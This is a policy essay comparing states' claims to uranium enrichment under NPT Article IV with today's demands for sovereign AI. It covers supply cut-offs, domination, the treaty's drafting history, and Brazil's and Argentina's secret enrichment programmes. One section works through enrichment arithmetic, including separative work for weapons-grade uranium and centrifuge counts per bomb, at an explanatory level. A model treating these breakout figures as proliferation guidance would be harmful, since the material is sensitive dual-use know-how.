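# Owning the Technology or Being Given Access to It: State Demands from NPT Article IV to Sovereign AI

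## Access, possession and dependence in nuclear power and AI

Many states want nuclear power and artificial intelligence (AI), but only a few produce the technology. The others usually buy what they need. Producer states enrich uranium and sell it for reactor fuel, or host the companies that train AI models and sell access to them over the internet. Some dependent states, meaning states that must obtain the technology from the producers, want to own the means of production too. They first sought their own enrichment plants, and more recently their own AI models, chips and data centres. The AI effort is now called sovereign AI, although governments disagree about how much of an AI system a state must control for the term to apply.

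The central issue in the dispute is the difference between access and sovereign capability. Access means using a technology that someone else holds and can withdraw. Sovereign capability is a state's ability to make, run and change the technology without another state's permission.

Access is usually cheaper than ownership. Enrichment makes up almost half the cost of nuclear fuel but only about 5 per cent of the cost of the electricity, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, and the world has had surplus enrichment capacity for years. A newcomer would have to build an expensive plant to save some part of that 5 per cent. Frontier AI is even more expensive. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, wants India to do its own research but would not ask his government to put tens of billions of dollars into training the largest models, according to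 The Indian Express' *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (2026). Cost therefore does not explain states' demand to own the technology. Law does not fully explain it either, although the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, promises its members the peaceful benefits of nuclear energy.

### From uranium ore to reactor fuel

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, atoms that behave alike chemically but differ slightly in weight. Only 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. A few reactor designs, such as the Canadian Candu, run on natural uranium, but most need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235. Raising the share to that level is called enrichment. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Overview* places enrichment after mining and milling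 and the conversion of uranium into a gas, and before fabrication into fuel.

Enrichment plants today use gas centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each machine achieves so little, engineers link hundreds or thousands in a cascade, passing the richer gas forward and the poorer gas back. The cascade produces two streams, the enriched product and a depleted remainder known as tails.

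Enrichment conserves uranium-235, so the natural uranium required can be calculated from the shares of uranium-235 in the product (xp), the feed (xf) and the tails (xt). Each kilogram of product needs (xp − xt) / (xf − xt) kilograms of feed. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (May 2026), the physicist John Holdren calculated that, with tails of 0.3 per cent, a kilogram of reactor fuel at 5 per cent takes 11.75 kilograms of natural uranium, and a kilogram at 93 per cent, the level that weapon designers prefer, takes 232.

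Suppliers sell enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which measure the effort involved. The standard formula gives a kilogram of uranium at concentration x the value V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)), and the separative work is the total value of the product and tails minus that of the feed. With Holdren's concentrations, this comes to 7.29 SWU for the kilogram of reactor fuel and 202 for the kilogram of weapons uranium. Buyers can use less natural uranium by buying more separative work. In the World Nuclear Association's example, a kilogram at 5 per cent takes either 7.9 SWU and 10.4 kilograms of natural uranium, or 8.9 SWU and 9.4 kilograms, depending on how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in the tails.

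A state that already makes reactor fuel is much closer to making weapons uranium than those totals suggest, even though they make it look nearly thirty times as hard to produce as fuel. Most of the work comes at the start, when the machines have to remove a great mass of uranium-238, and the mass left to process shrinks with every step. A tonne of natural uranium yields 120 to 130 kilograms of power-reactor fuel but only 5.6 kilograms of weapons-grade material. Holdren calculated that a plant needs 19.7 kilograms of 5 per cent fuel and 58 further SWU to make one kilogram of uranium at 93 per cent. Making that fuel had already taken about 144 SWU, or 71 per cent of the total work.

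The scale of a civilian programme also matters. A large reactor uses about 20,000 kilograms of fuel a year, which takes 146,000 SWU, or the output of some 2,900 modern centrifuges. On Holdren's figures, a simple gun-type bomb needs about 10,000 SWU and a more efficient implosion weapon about half that. The centrifuges that feed one reactor could therefore enrich enough uranium each year for roughly 15 gun-type bombs or 30 implosion weapons. *Uranium Enrichment* (2021), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, explains that a country that has mastered centrifuges can rearrange the same machines into cascades for either purpose. A fuel plant differs from a weapons plant in how its operators connect the machines and in what inspectors see. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out these inspections and the accounting that goes with them, which together are called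 safeguards. The time a state would need to move from the permitted use to the forbidden one is its breakout time.

### Using a model and holding its weights

The AI systems in dispute are mostly large language models. Such a model is a program that calculates which piece of text is likely to follow the text it is given. By repeating this calculation, it can write an answer, a translation or software. The results depend on the model's weights, a list that can contain billions of numbers or more.

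Training sets those numbers. Developers run enormous quantities of text through the program, compare each prediction with what came next, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, then train the model further on examples and ratings of good behaviour. Inference means running the finished model. The weights stay fixed, and each answer needs only a tiny fraction of the computing that training took, though the total bill for millions of users is large. The chips and data centres used for both stages are called compute.

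Most customers never hold the weights. They send requests over the internet to the developer's servers and get answers back, usually through an interface their own software can use (an API). The developer can alter the model, raise the price, refuse a customer or switch the service off. A customer with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model with no outside connection and adjust it by further training, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

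The nuclear comparison fits only in part. Reactor fuel is spent after about three years, whereas a model's weights can be used indefinitely. But the weights come without the training data, code or staff needed to make a successor. A state with a downloaded model is therefore more independent than a buyer of fuel but less independent than the owner of an enrichment plant. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, place sovereignty at the training stage, the inference stage or both, and note that it can be lost later, because a model that began as wholly domestic may pick up foreign dependencies through updates and links to outside services. Chips are a further dependence, since American firms design most of the advanced ones and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them.

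### Three complaints about dependence

Officials who object to relying on a foreign supplier tend to conflate three complaints. The first is that the supply could stop. The second is that the supplier's power to stop it is a form of subjection, even if the supplier never uses it. The third is that the buyer never learns to build the technology itself. Each has a different remedy, so a measure that removes the fear of a cut-off may not address the other two. The nuclear and AI cases below bear on all three complaints.

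The plainest complaint is that a supplier can cut off access. Iran's one power reactor, at Bushehr, runs on fuel that Russia supplies and takes back after use. Holdren suggests that Iran may enrich its own uranium to guard against losing that supply, to fuel future reactors, or to have a weapons option, and thinks a combination is most likely. On 12 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic said that the US Commerce Department had ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It complied by disabling them for every customer. Ashish Tandon, who runs the Indian security firm Indusface, complained in Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* that a product in daily commercial use had become unavailable within ninety minutes. A country that loses its nuclear fuel supply has more warning, because a loaded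 reactor keeps running until its next refuelling.

A complaint of this kind is a prediction, and people can reasonably disagree about how likely it is to come true. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* described many European companies that kept buying American models after the June order because the models were better and quicker to deploy. A buyer who does worry can keep a stockpile, sign up a second supplier or keep a copy of some model's weights without building the technology.

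**Subjection** is harder to identify because it can exist even when nothing goes wrong. The fullest account of why an unused power might matter comes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who understands freedom as non-domination. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit (2016) holds that a person is free in a choice to the extent that nobody has a power of arbitrary interference in it, whether or not that power is used. Such a power is the ability to remove an option, attach a penalty to it or deceive the person about it, without the person's permission or control. The standard case in *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) is the Roman slave whose master lets him do as he likes but who remains a slave. Prospect's *Just freedom* gives a domestic example from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which Torvald denies his wife Nora nothing but has tremendous power over her. Pettit's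 working standard is the eyeball test, under which people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference.

A state can receive its nuclear fuel and still depend on the supplier. In 2007 the Russian state corporation Rosatom set up an enrichment centre at Angarsk in Siberia, in which Ukraine took a share, and from 2012 the centre supplied Ukraine's state fuel company with 60,000 SWU a year. Ukraine was a part-owner and got its deliveries, but the plant was in Russia under Russian management. The same objection is raised about AI in The Dong-Ilbo's *Who controls access to AI?* (2026), where a South Korean columnist went beyond the June shutdown to ask who decides what counts as a risk and who grants or refuses permission. *Programmable Sovereignty* calls this condition the "N‑2 problem": only two states can attempt the whole of AI technology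 alone, and the rest live with a dependence that either of the two can exploit at will. Even those two may not be self-sufficient, since they rely on chips made abroad.

It is unclear how far the idea of domination between persons applies to states, partly because declining to sell may not count as interference. Pettit's list of ways outsiders can dominate a people includes a corporation that threatens to relocate unless taxes fall and an international agency that threatens to withhold assistance. Withholding therefore seems to count when it gives the holder leverage over a state's other decisions, which it does only if the state has no alternative. A baker who can turn customers away does not dominate anyone in a town with ten bakers. Uranium enrichment, by contrast, has few suppliers, and by the World Nuclear Association's count four companies held nearly all commercial capacity in 2022.

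Pettit also sets limits on how the argument extends to states. He objects to the domination of a state because its citizens lose control of it, not because dominating a corporate body is bad in itself. The argument therefore offers much less support to a government that its citizens never controlled. It protects only what he calls sovereign liberties, choices that every people can make at once without harming the others, and he leaves the list to international debate. Most of the dispute is over whether domestic enrichment belongs on that list, because an enrichment plant gives neighbouring states grounds for fear. In his view, a constraint that a state has endorsed in a treaty does not dominate it, and an international order that deters interference may be enough protection, so he does not propose self-sufficiency as the remedy. His test is whether states' representatives can speak frankly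 to one another without any of them having to plead. A dependent state might pass this test without enriching any uranium itself, if rules that it helped to write really bound its supplier.

The complaint about **learning** comes from buyers who receive the product on time, and may even own shares in the factory, but are no closer to being able to make it themselves. Eurodif, a large French enrichment plant that opened in 1978, was owned by France, with 60 per cent, and by Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran. France's partners were entitled to a share of the enriched uranium but got no access to the technology. Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company, doesn't share its centrifuge designs even with the states that host its plants.

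In AI the same complaint explains why a domestic data centre may not satisfy a government. Pratyush Kumar, chief executive of the Indian model developer Sarvam AI, warned after the June shutdown against confusing access with ownership, and described sovereign AI as the ability to use and improve systems within one's own perimeter. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems. Products sold as sovereign may not provide this. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concluded that those of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI often change the form of dependence on these companies without ending it.

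Possession does not guarantee learning either. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) describes a gap between possession and use. A ministry may host a model at home and still lack the staff to judge whether it works, or find that leaving its cloud provider means rewriting applications, moving large datasets, rebuilding its customised models and retraining everyone. Closing the gap requires skills that take years to build and that suppliers have reasons to withhold. Nuclear suppliers have security reasons as well as commercial ones, because the skills that make a country a competent enricher also shorten its breakout time. Urenco has said that if international enrichment centres ever use its machines, the centres' members will not have access to the technology inside.

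## What Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises

The legal case for national enrichment rests mostly on Article IV of the NPT. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Article I forbids them to hand over nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices, or to help anyone else make them. Article II forbids all other members to receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire such devices, and Article III requires those members to accept IAEA safeguards. The first paragraph of Article IV preserves a right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the second commits members to exchange and co-operation in peaceful uses.

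Diplomats negotiated most of the treaty's text in Geneva between 1965 and 1968, in an eighteen-nation committee co-chaired by the United States and the Soviet Union. In *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Shaker (1980) reconstructs the bargaining clause by clause. He watched much of it as a member of the Egyptian delegation. The superpowers' first drafts dealt only with stopping the spread of weapons. An article on peaceful uses appeared in August 1967, and other governments spent the next nine months trying to strengthen it.

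### The right in the first paragraph

The first paragraph of Article IV provides that nothing in the treaty affects the "inalienable right" of all members to develop "research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes". Lawyers call this a savings clause because it preserves an existing right that the rest of the treaty might otherwise seem to limit. Mark Goodman, a retired State Department official who worked on the treaty for thirty years, traced this right to the general right of sovereign states to use natural resources in their own interest in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (2026). In September 1968, Romania's delegate to a conference of non-nuclear-weapon states similarly called it an essential attribute of national sovereignty. The paragraph does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used fuel.

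Members hold this right "without discrimination". Romania had wanted to add "on a basis of equality", but Canada's delegate thought the two phrases meant the same thing, and Romania dropped the proposal. Industrial countries cared about the clause as much as poor ones did. Willy Brandt, then West Germany's foreign minister, told the Bundestag in April 1967 that his country's future as a modern industrial state depended on unhindered peaceful use of nuclear energy.

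States must also exercise the right "in conformity with Articles I and II". Brazil tried twice to widen it to cover nuclear explosives for civil engineering, which some governments then hoped to use to dig canals. The superpowers refused because such a device could serve equally well as a bomb. Article V instead promised that the nuclear-weapon states would make the benefits of peaceful explosions available to the other states.

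Whether enrichment conforms to Article II depends on when the manufacture of a weapon begins. In 1966 Alva Myrdal, Sweden's delegate, described the process as a long ladder with many rungs and asked on which rung the prohibition should fall. She thought that forbidding only the final assembly would be too late and that policing laboratory research would be intrusive. In November 1967 the Swiss government proposed that manufacture did not cover uranium enrichment or plutonium extraction for civil purposes, and suggested that the two superpowers could confirm this.

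At the Senate's 1968 hearings on the treaty, William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and one of the treaty's negotiators, declined to define "manufacture" in Article II fully and offered a test of purpose instead. Evidence that a state intended an activity to produce an explosive device would point to a violation, as would building a prototype or components with no other use. But "neither uranium enrichment nor the stockpiling of fissionable material" for a peaceful programme would violate Article II if both were under safeguards. Foster said reactors fuelled with plutonium would not violate it either. He added that safeguards would help allay suspicion but would not by themselves prove compliance.

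Goodman reports that American negotiators told other governments the same thing about enrichment. He treats their statements as authoritative because Washington and Moscow wrote the text and decided which amendments to accept. The physicist James Acton, who quoted Foster in Arms Control Wonk's *What Does Article IV Mean?* (2008), was more cautious. He found it striking how explicit the Americans had been, but thought one paragraph of Senate testimony hardly settled a point of international law. He also thought Foster's test was weak because outsiders cannot reliably establish a government's intentions. This problem is acute for enrichment, since making reactor fuel takes most of the work needed to make weapons uranium.

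### The exchange in the second paragraph

The second paragraph of Article IV gives all members a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of information, materials and equipment for peaceful uses, and commits them to "facilitate" it. The August 1967 draft included only the right to take part, and that right covered only the exchange of information.

Nigeria wanted to replace the right to participate with an undertaking to facilitate. Its delegate argued that participation takes two parties, so a right to it means little unless those who hold the knowledge are obliged to co-operate. The United States at first saw no need for the change. The final text, completed in New York in May 1968, kept the right and added the undertaking. The American delegate there called the result a "commitment to action" by the nuclear powers and by anyone else able to help.

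Italy was concerned about fuel because it had little coal or oil, remembered its wartime difficulties in getting coal from Germany, and was building reactors that ran on enriched uranium, which came mainly from the United States. It proposed a separate paragraph on the supply of nuclear materials and equipment, so that states without nuclear weapons could count on getting them at all times. The drafters instead added only the words "equipment" and "materials" to the sentence on exchange. They put a stronger statement outside the treaty, in the General Assembly resolution that commended it, which declared that signatories "will be able to acquire" nuclear materials, as well as equipment for processing and producing them.

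Mexico asked for the most, proposing that members able to do so should "have the duty to contribute" to the development of nuclear industries elsewhere, especially in states without nuclear weapons. Its delegate wanted a legal obligation, though he admitted that it would be an imperfect one whose effect depended on the will of the nuclear powers. Canada feared an obligation to grant every request. Britain worried that some countries would expect to get for free what others had worked hard to produce, and the United States found Mexico's proposal too sweeping. Under the treaty's milder wording, members in a position to do so shall "co-operate in contributing". Shaker agreed with an earlier commentator that this is weaker than a plain promise to contribute. Chile obtained the closing phrase about the needs of developing areas.

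American officials described these commitments cautiously to the Senate. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said that members would have to co-operate only as far as they were able, and that reciprocity might be a factor. His commission later told senators that Article IV did not oblige the United States to meet every request or override its Atomic Energy Act, and that Washington would still decide its relations with other countries case by case. Seaborg's statement is consistent with the American delegate's speech in New York, but a government that had heard only that speech could fairly have expected more.

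Some governments had been sceptical before that speech. India's delegate saw no binding commitment in the draft paragraph. Belgium's delegate warned that without real co-operation the division between nuclear haves and have-nots would spread from weapons to industry. Later critics made this objection more strongly, as a charge of nuclear apartheid.

The secrecy of enrichment methods caused a separate dispute after the text was final. At the conference of non-nuclear-weapon states in September 1968, Spain's delegate protested that the nuclear powers were breaking the spirit of Article IV by keeping these methods secret. Switzerland drafted a resolution calling for effective access to the technology, then accepted a milder one. The adopted version only invited the nuclear powers to tell the IAEA from time to time whether they might declassify information, so far as national security allowed.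 Both delegates were making the complaint about learning described in the previous section, and very little in the treaty supported them.

Article IV's second paragraph has still had practical results. By Goodman's figures, the IAEA's yearly spending on technical assistance rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024, about 50% more than inflation, population growth and a larger membership can explain. The money went largely to medicine, farming and training, which helped countries use nuclear technology but did not enable them to enrich uranium.

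### The claim to the whole fuel cycle

The rule for interpreting treaties, set out in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, is to start from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Interpreters must also consider any later agreement among the members about what the words mean, and how the members have since applied the treaty.

A government that claims a right to the whole fuel cycle can argue from the text alone. The paragraph covers the "production" of nuclear energy without listing forbidden methods, and its only stated limits are those in Articles I and II. The drafters banned nuclear explosives despite their civilian uses, but they did not ban enrichment, even though Myrdal and others had asked where to draw the line. Foster then confirmed that safeguarded enrichment was lawful.

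Many governments have read the article this way. Sokolski (2010), in *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, opposed this broad reading but conceded that Iran, Japan, Germany, the Netherlands, South Africa, Brazil and the United States all held it. Iran has since made this reading the legal basis for refusing to give up enrichment.

A second claim, that suppliers must also share the technology, often accompanies the first. Developing countries argue that the "fullest possible" exchange has to include enrichment, since the treaty draws no line between sensitive and ordinary technologies. The American law professor Daniel Joyner made the most developed legal case for this claim in a 2011 book. He argued that states without nuclear weapons accepted the ban on acquiring them in return for peaceful uses of nuclear energy and disarmament, so the treaty has three purposes of equal weight.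 On this view, suppliers that put extra conditions on sales, such as requiring buyers to give up enrichment, are breaking their side of a contract.

Norman Wulf, who led the American delegation to the 2000 review conference, disputed this in *Misinterpreting the NPT*, published by the Arms Control Association. He contrasted the absolute prohibitions of Articles I and II with the weak verb "facilitate" and the vague "possible" in Article IV. He also argued that states without nuclear weapons had received more than a promise of help in return for their pledges, since each gained from its neighbours' pledges. Before the 1995 conference that made the treaty permanent, an official in West Africa told him that his country was not currently worried about its neighbours' nuclear ambitions but could not say the same for 25 years ahead.

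Wulf is right that Article IV does not require suppliers to share everything. If it already did, Mexico would have had no reason to ask for a duty to supply, and Canada would have had no reason to resist one. But his argument does not affect the freedom to enrich, because a state can have that freedom even if no one is obliged to supply it with centrifuges.

### Permission without entitlement

Goodman argues that the treaty generally permits enrichment and reprocessing that do not serve weapons, but gives no state a right to any particular technology and obliges no supplier to provide one. He adds that this vagueness was deliberate, because the negotiators rejected amendments that would have spelled out fuel-cycle rights and supply obligations. In Shaker's account, however, the rejected amendments mostly concern supply and assistance, so they are much better evidence that suppliers have no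 duty to help than that the freedom to enrich is weak.

Later practice supports the same view. American law imposed conditions on nuclear exports before the treaty existed, and Washington kept them afterwards. In 1992 the main exporting states agreed to sell only to countries that put all their nuclear activities under safeguards. Wulf points out that the members knew about that rule when they extended the treaty indefinitely three years later. Most of the exporters that adopted such rules had no nuclear weapons themselves.

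Goodman also explains how a state can lose the article's protection. Safeguards create a presumption that a programme is peaceful, but secret work destroys that presumption, as happened when inspectors confirmed in 2003 that Iran had hidden nuclear activities. The Security Council can then impose sanctions because its powers come from the United Nations Charter, which the treaty did not alter.

Goodman and Wulf both served a supplier government, and their reading suits suppliers. It leaves a state free to enrich uranium if it can develop the technology unaided, while the countries that already make centrifuges agree not to sell them. This freedom has little practical value for most members, which is a serious complaint about the bargain but not evidence that the text promises more.

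### Limits from safeguards and economics

Sokolski, who directs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center in Washington, and Robert Zarate, who wrote a chapter in the same 2010 volume, think that even the permission is narrower than Goodman allows. Zarate derives from the treaty three conditions that a nuclear activity must meet. It must bring an economic benefit, because the preamble speaks of sharing the "benefits" of nuclear technology. It must carry a low risk of spreading weapons, to satisfy Articles I and II. And the IAEA must be able to safeguard it effectively, because Article III exists to verify the other obligations. Zarate presents this as a plausible reading consistent with the treaty, without claiming that it is the only correct one.

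Sokolski's best argument is an analogy with peaceful nuclear explosions. The treaty kept the explosives away from states without weapons but promised them the benefits. By the same logic, those states could receive reactor fuel without receiving the plants that make it. By 1995 no state had asked the IAEA for explosion services, and the review conference recorded that the benefits had not materialised, but nobody thought that a right had been violated. Sokolski takes this as proof that members can revise their understanding of an article without amending it when its technical assumptions turn out to be wrong.

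Sokolski believes that the assumptions about enrichment have also turned out wrong. In the 1970s governments hoped that inspectors could safeguard fuel-making plants. Since then, he argues, bomb-usable material has gone unaccounted for in Japan and Britain, and inspectors have failed to find covert plants elsewhere. Inspections offer no protection if they detect a diversion too late to stop it. He also asks why the treaty should protect an activity that loses money. That objection has some merit, since a newcomer could save so little by enriching its own uranium.

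The treaty's text does not support the analogy, however. Articles I and II ban nuclear explosive devices by name, and no article bans enrichment plants. Zarate cites a Burmese delegate who said in 1966 that renouncing weapons would in effect mean giving up the production of fissionable material, but this was one delegation's view two years before the treaty was finished, and Foster told the Senate the opposite. The case for an economic condition is weaker still, because Article IV contains no test of profitability and someone would have to decide which national energy policies pass. A government that fears being cut off may reasonably pay extra for security of supply.

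The condition about safeguards has better support. Foster's assurance covered only safeguarded enrichment, so a state that refuses inspection cannot rely on it. The negotiators never went further and said that enrichment under full inspection falls outside the right because the warning might come too late.

### What the review conferences added

The members meet roughly every five years to review the treaty, and both sides of the argument can quote from the final documents they adopt by consensus. In 2000 the conference restated the right as one that members exercise in conformity with Articles I, II and III. Zarate noted the addition of Article III, which makes explicit a link with safeguards that Article IV only implies. The Non-Aligned Movement, to which most developing countries belong, used the same formula at its 2006 summit, so the condition has support well beyond the suppliers.

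The other side relies on a sentence about fuel-cycle choices that dates from a 1978 special session of the UN General Assembly. The session's final document called on states to respect each country's decisions on peaceful nuclear energy without jeopardising its fuel-cycle policies or its co-operation agreements. The final document of the 2000 NPT review conference contains nearly the same sentence, and the 2010 conference's action plan repeats it as Action 47.

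This language weakens Sokolski and Zarate's reading, because a promise to respect every country's fuel-cycle policy would make little sense if the article protected only profitable and easily inspected activities. It also supports a state that other governments are pressing to renounce enrichment. But respecting a choice does not mean supplying the means to carry it out, and a supplier can cite the same sentence to defend its own policy of refusing to export enrichment plants. The sentence therefore fits Goodman's permission without entitlement better than Joyner's duty to supply.

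The legal weight of such sentences is disputed. Joyner treats consensus documents as later agreements on the treaty's meaning. Wulf regards them as solemn political commitments without the force of law, and recalls that the negotiators in 2000 deliberately chose words vague enough to cover opposing views. If Wulf is right, neither the reference to Article III nor the sentence on fuel-cycle choices has legal force.

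NPT members have not agreed on a final document at a review conference since 2010. Disputes over other matters blocked agreement in 2015 (a proposed Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction) and 2022 (Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant). Before the next conference opened in New York on 27 April 2026, Goodman advised delegates to leave the question of rights alone. Goodman argued that some states would object to any text asserting a right of access, that others would object to any text limiting it, and that only quoting the treaty without elaboration could win consensus.

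The 2026 conference broke down on 22 May without adopting anything on Article IV. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, decided not to put the eight-page draft to the delegates. According to Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), he said a major obstacle was a paragraph declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on keeping a reference to Iran. Iran rejected it, and protested that the drafters had removed an earlier condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities. The drafters had already made concessions to Iran, however. According to Geo.tv's *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), the first draft referred to Iran's "non-compliance" with its obligations, but the final version did not.

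Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blamed the deadlock on a single regional issue, although Viet spoke of difficulties with more than one section. The dispute over the attacks involves Article IV because Iran holds that bombing its plants violated its right to peaceful nuclear energy. The three readings of the article concern what a state may build and what others must sell it, not attacks on existing plants, and the paragraph that preserves the right does not oblige states to leave a finished plant intact. The members last agreed on wording about the article in 2010, and Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, listed peaceful uses among the divisions that remained after the conference.

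## Secret enrichment in Brazil and Argentina

Article IV leaves a state free to enrich uranium if it can develop the technology without help. Brazil and Argentina tried to develop it themselves from the late 1970s, although neither belonged to the NPT, which their governments considered discriminatory. Both countries were under military rule and began their programmes in secret after foreign suppliers refused them fuel or equipment. Argentina announced its success in 1983 and Brazil in 1987. They later opened their plants to inspectors without renouncing enrichment.

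### Brazil's search for a supplier

Brazil wanted enrichment long before it quarrelled with the United States over fuel. It had supplied uranium ore to the wartime American bomb project, and in the early 1950s its officials began to ask for nuclear technology in return for minerals. They called this policy "specific compensation", according to Patti's *Origins and Evolution of the Brazilian Nuclear Program (1947-2011)*. Its chief advocate, Admiral Álvaro Alberto, ordered centrifuges from the University of Göttingen in West Germany. Documents published by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, show that American authorities had them seized before delivery.

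Brazil's military government, which took power in 1964, refused to sign the NPT, arguing that the treaty would permanently limit the technological development of states without nuclear weapons. But in 1971 it ordered its first power reactor, Angra 1, from the American company Westinghouse, and the US Atomic Energy Commission agreed to sell the enriched fuel. Brazil also asked for help with an enrichment plant, though the US government excluded that from the deal.

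In the summer of 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission had more orders for enriched uranium than its plants could fill. It made its contracts for foreign reactors conditional and told Brazil that it could not guarantee fuel for its future reactors. Patti and Spektor (2020) point out in *We Are Not a Nonproliferation Agency* that the contracts allowed this, but Brazilian officials took offence, partly because Washington had not suspended similar contracts with Israel and Egypt. India's nuclear test that May had also made American officials warier of selling nuclear technology to developing countries. When a State Department team came to Brazil in November to ask about its intentions, the Brazilians replied that they could hardly give up the fuel cycle while Washington felt free to suspend their fuel.

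The suspension strengthened an existing case for enrichment. In April 1974, before India's test, the foreign minister advised President Ernesto Geisel to look for European partners in enrichment. *Parallel Power Play* (Dunlap, 2017), a history of both programmes, quotes the minister's worry that Argentina already had a working reactor that produced 150 kilograms of plutonium a year. The oil shock of 1973 added urgency, since Brazil imported most of its oil.

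West Germany wanted to sell because its main reactor builder was short of cash. In June 1975 the West German government agreed to supply Brazil with up to eight reactors by 1990 and equipment for the whole fuel cycle, including enrichment and reprocessing, under IAEA safeguards. Patti describes the deal as the largest technology transfer an industrialised country had ever agreed with an industrialising one.

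Brazil had wanted centrifuges, but the West German government had decided in 1974 not to export them, because Washington was pressing it not to and because it shared the technology with its British and Dutch partners in Urenco. It did not tell Brazil at once, probably for fear of losing the reactor orders. Instead it offered the jet nozzle, which no one had yet shown to work on an industrial scale. A jet-nozzle plant blows a mixture of hydrogen and uranium gas at high speed along a curved wall with a radius of about a tenth of a millimetre. The heavier uranium-238 concentrates near the wall, and a blade separates it from the lighter stream. The plant has to repeat this step about 500 times to make reactor fuel enriched to 3 per cent, and it uses even more electricity than older methods.

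Brazilian physicists objected that the government had kept them out of the negotiations, and critics asked whether the country was buying a technology or a research project. The physicist José Israel Vargas saw an advantage in buying a research project, because Brazil would for once help to develop a process instead of importing a finished one. José Goldemberg, the deal's most persistent critic, thought Brazil would gain control of the technology only by building a complete reactor with its own methods.

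By February 1978 the reactors were behind schedule, costs were rising, and Geisel's advisers were dissatisfied with the jet nozzle. The Wilson Center's record of a meeting that month shows that Geisel and his foreign minister were willing to consider joining the NPT if necessary to get German centrifuges, but Brazil did not join. Its National Security Council had meanwhile identified a more basic gap. West Germany had not transferred the process for making uranium hexafluoride, the gas that every enrichment plant needs. France and Britain would not sell that technology unless Brazil put all its nuclear activities under safeguards.

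In 1978 and 1979 the Brazilian government decided to develop enrichment itself, outside the German agreement and without inspectors. The "parallel programme", as it became known, soon extended to the rest of the fuel cycle. The National Nuclear Energy Commission coordinated it with the armed forces. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists a separate project for each service, with the navy working on centrifuges, the air force on laser enrichment and the army on a graphite reactor. Only the navy's project produced a working enrichment method. By the early 1980s Brazil could make the uranium gas used in centrifuges at a plant in São Paulo, and the navy had enriched uranium in its own centrifuges.

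President José Sarney, the first civilian president after the dictatorship ended in 1985, announced in September 1987 that Brazil had enriched uranium. According to the Wilson Center, Brazil had bought material and know-how abroad and co-operated with Iraq, China and Argentina. The German deal had produced little. Its first reactor did not start until 2000, and the jet nozzle never became a commercial enrichment method.

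### Argentina and technological autonomy

Argentina's programme followed the doctrine of Jorge Sabato, a metallurgist at the National Atomic Energy Commission (CNEA), who believed that a country learns a technology by doing as much of the work as it can. He thought a country importing a plant should break the design down into its parts and buy abroad only those that its own firms could not make. He also wanted the state to give new technology firms their first contracts, so that they could grow, serve the rest of industry and eventually repay the public money. In 1976 CNEA and the province of Río Negro founded such a firm, INVAP, which received no annual budget and had to support itself through sales. It later became one of the world's leading builders of research reactors.

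Technological autonomy in this sense did not at first require enrichment. For its first power reactor, Atucha I, Argentina chose a design that runs on natural uranium, because its planners thought enrichment was beyond the country's reach. This design needs heavy water, in which the hydrogen is the heavier isotope deuterium, to slow the neutrons. The planners expected heavy water to be easier to buy than enriched uranium.

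After India's test, suppliers tightened the terms for both. Canada, which was building Argentina's second power reactor, began insisting in December 1976 that Argentina join the NPT and accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, though the contracts had not required this. It also stopped selling heavy water. When the American secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, visited in November 1977, CNEA's president, Admiral Carlos Castro Madero, told him that Argentina would ratify the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America, if the United States sold it heavy water. In March 1978 President Jimmy Carter instead signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which required any customer to accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities and reopened existing contracts. The United States then stopped supplying enriched uranium for Argentina's five small research reactors.

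Argentina's government paid heavily to avoid Canada's conditions. It bought its next reactor from West Germany and a heavy-water plant from a Swiss firm, and the Swiss government asked for safeguards on that plant alone. Dunlap reports that the Canadians would have supplied both a reactor and a heavy-water plant for the price of the German reactor. The Swiss plant cost about $1 billion, three times the original estimate, and did not open until 1994. Argentina had also bought it ready-made, which Sabato had advised against.

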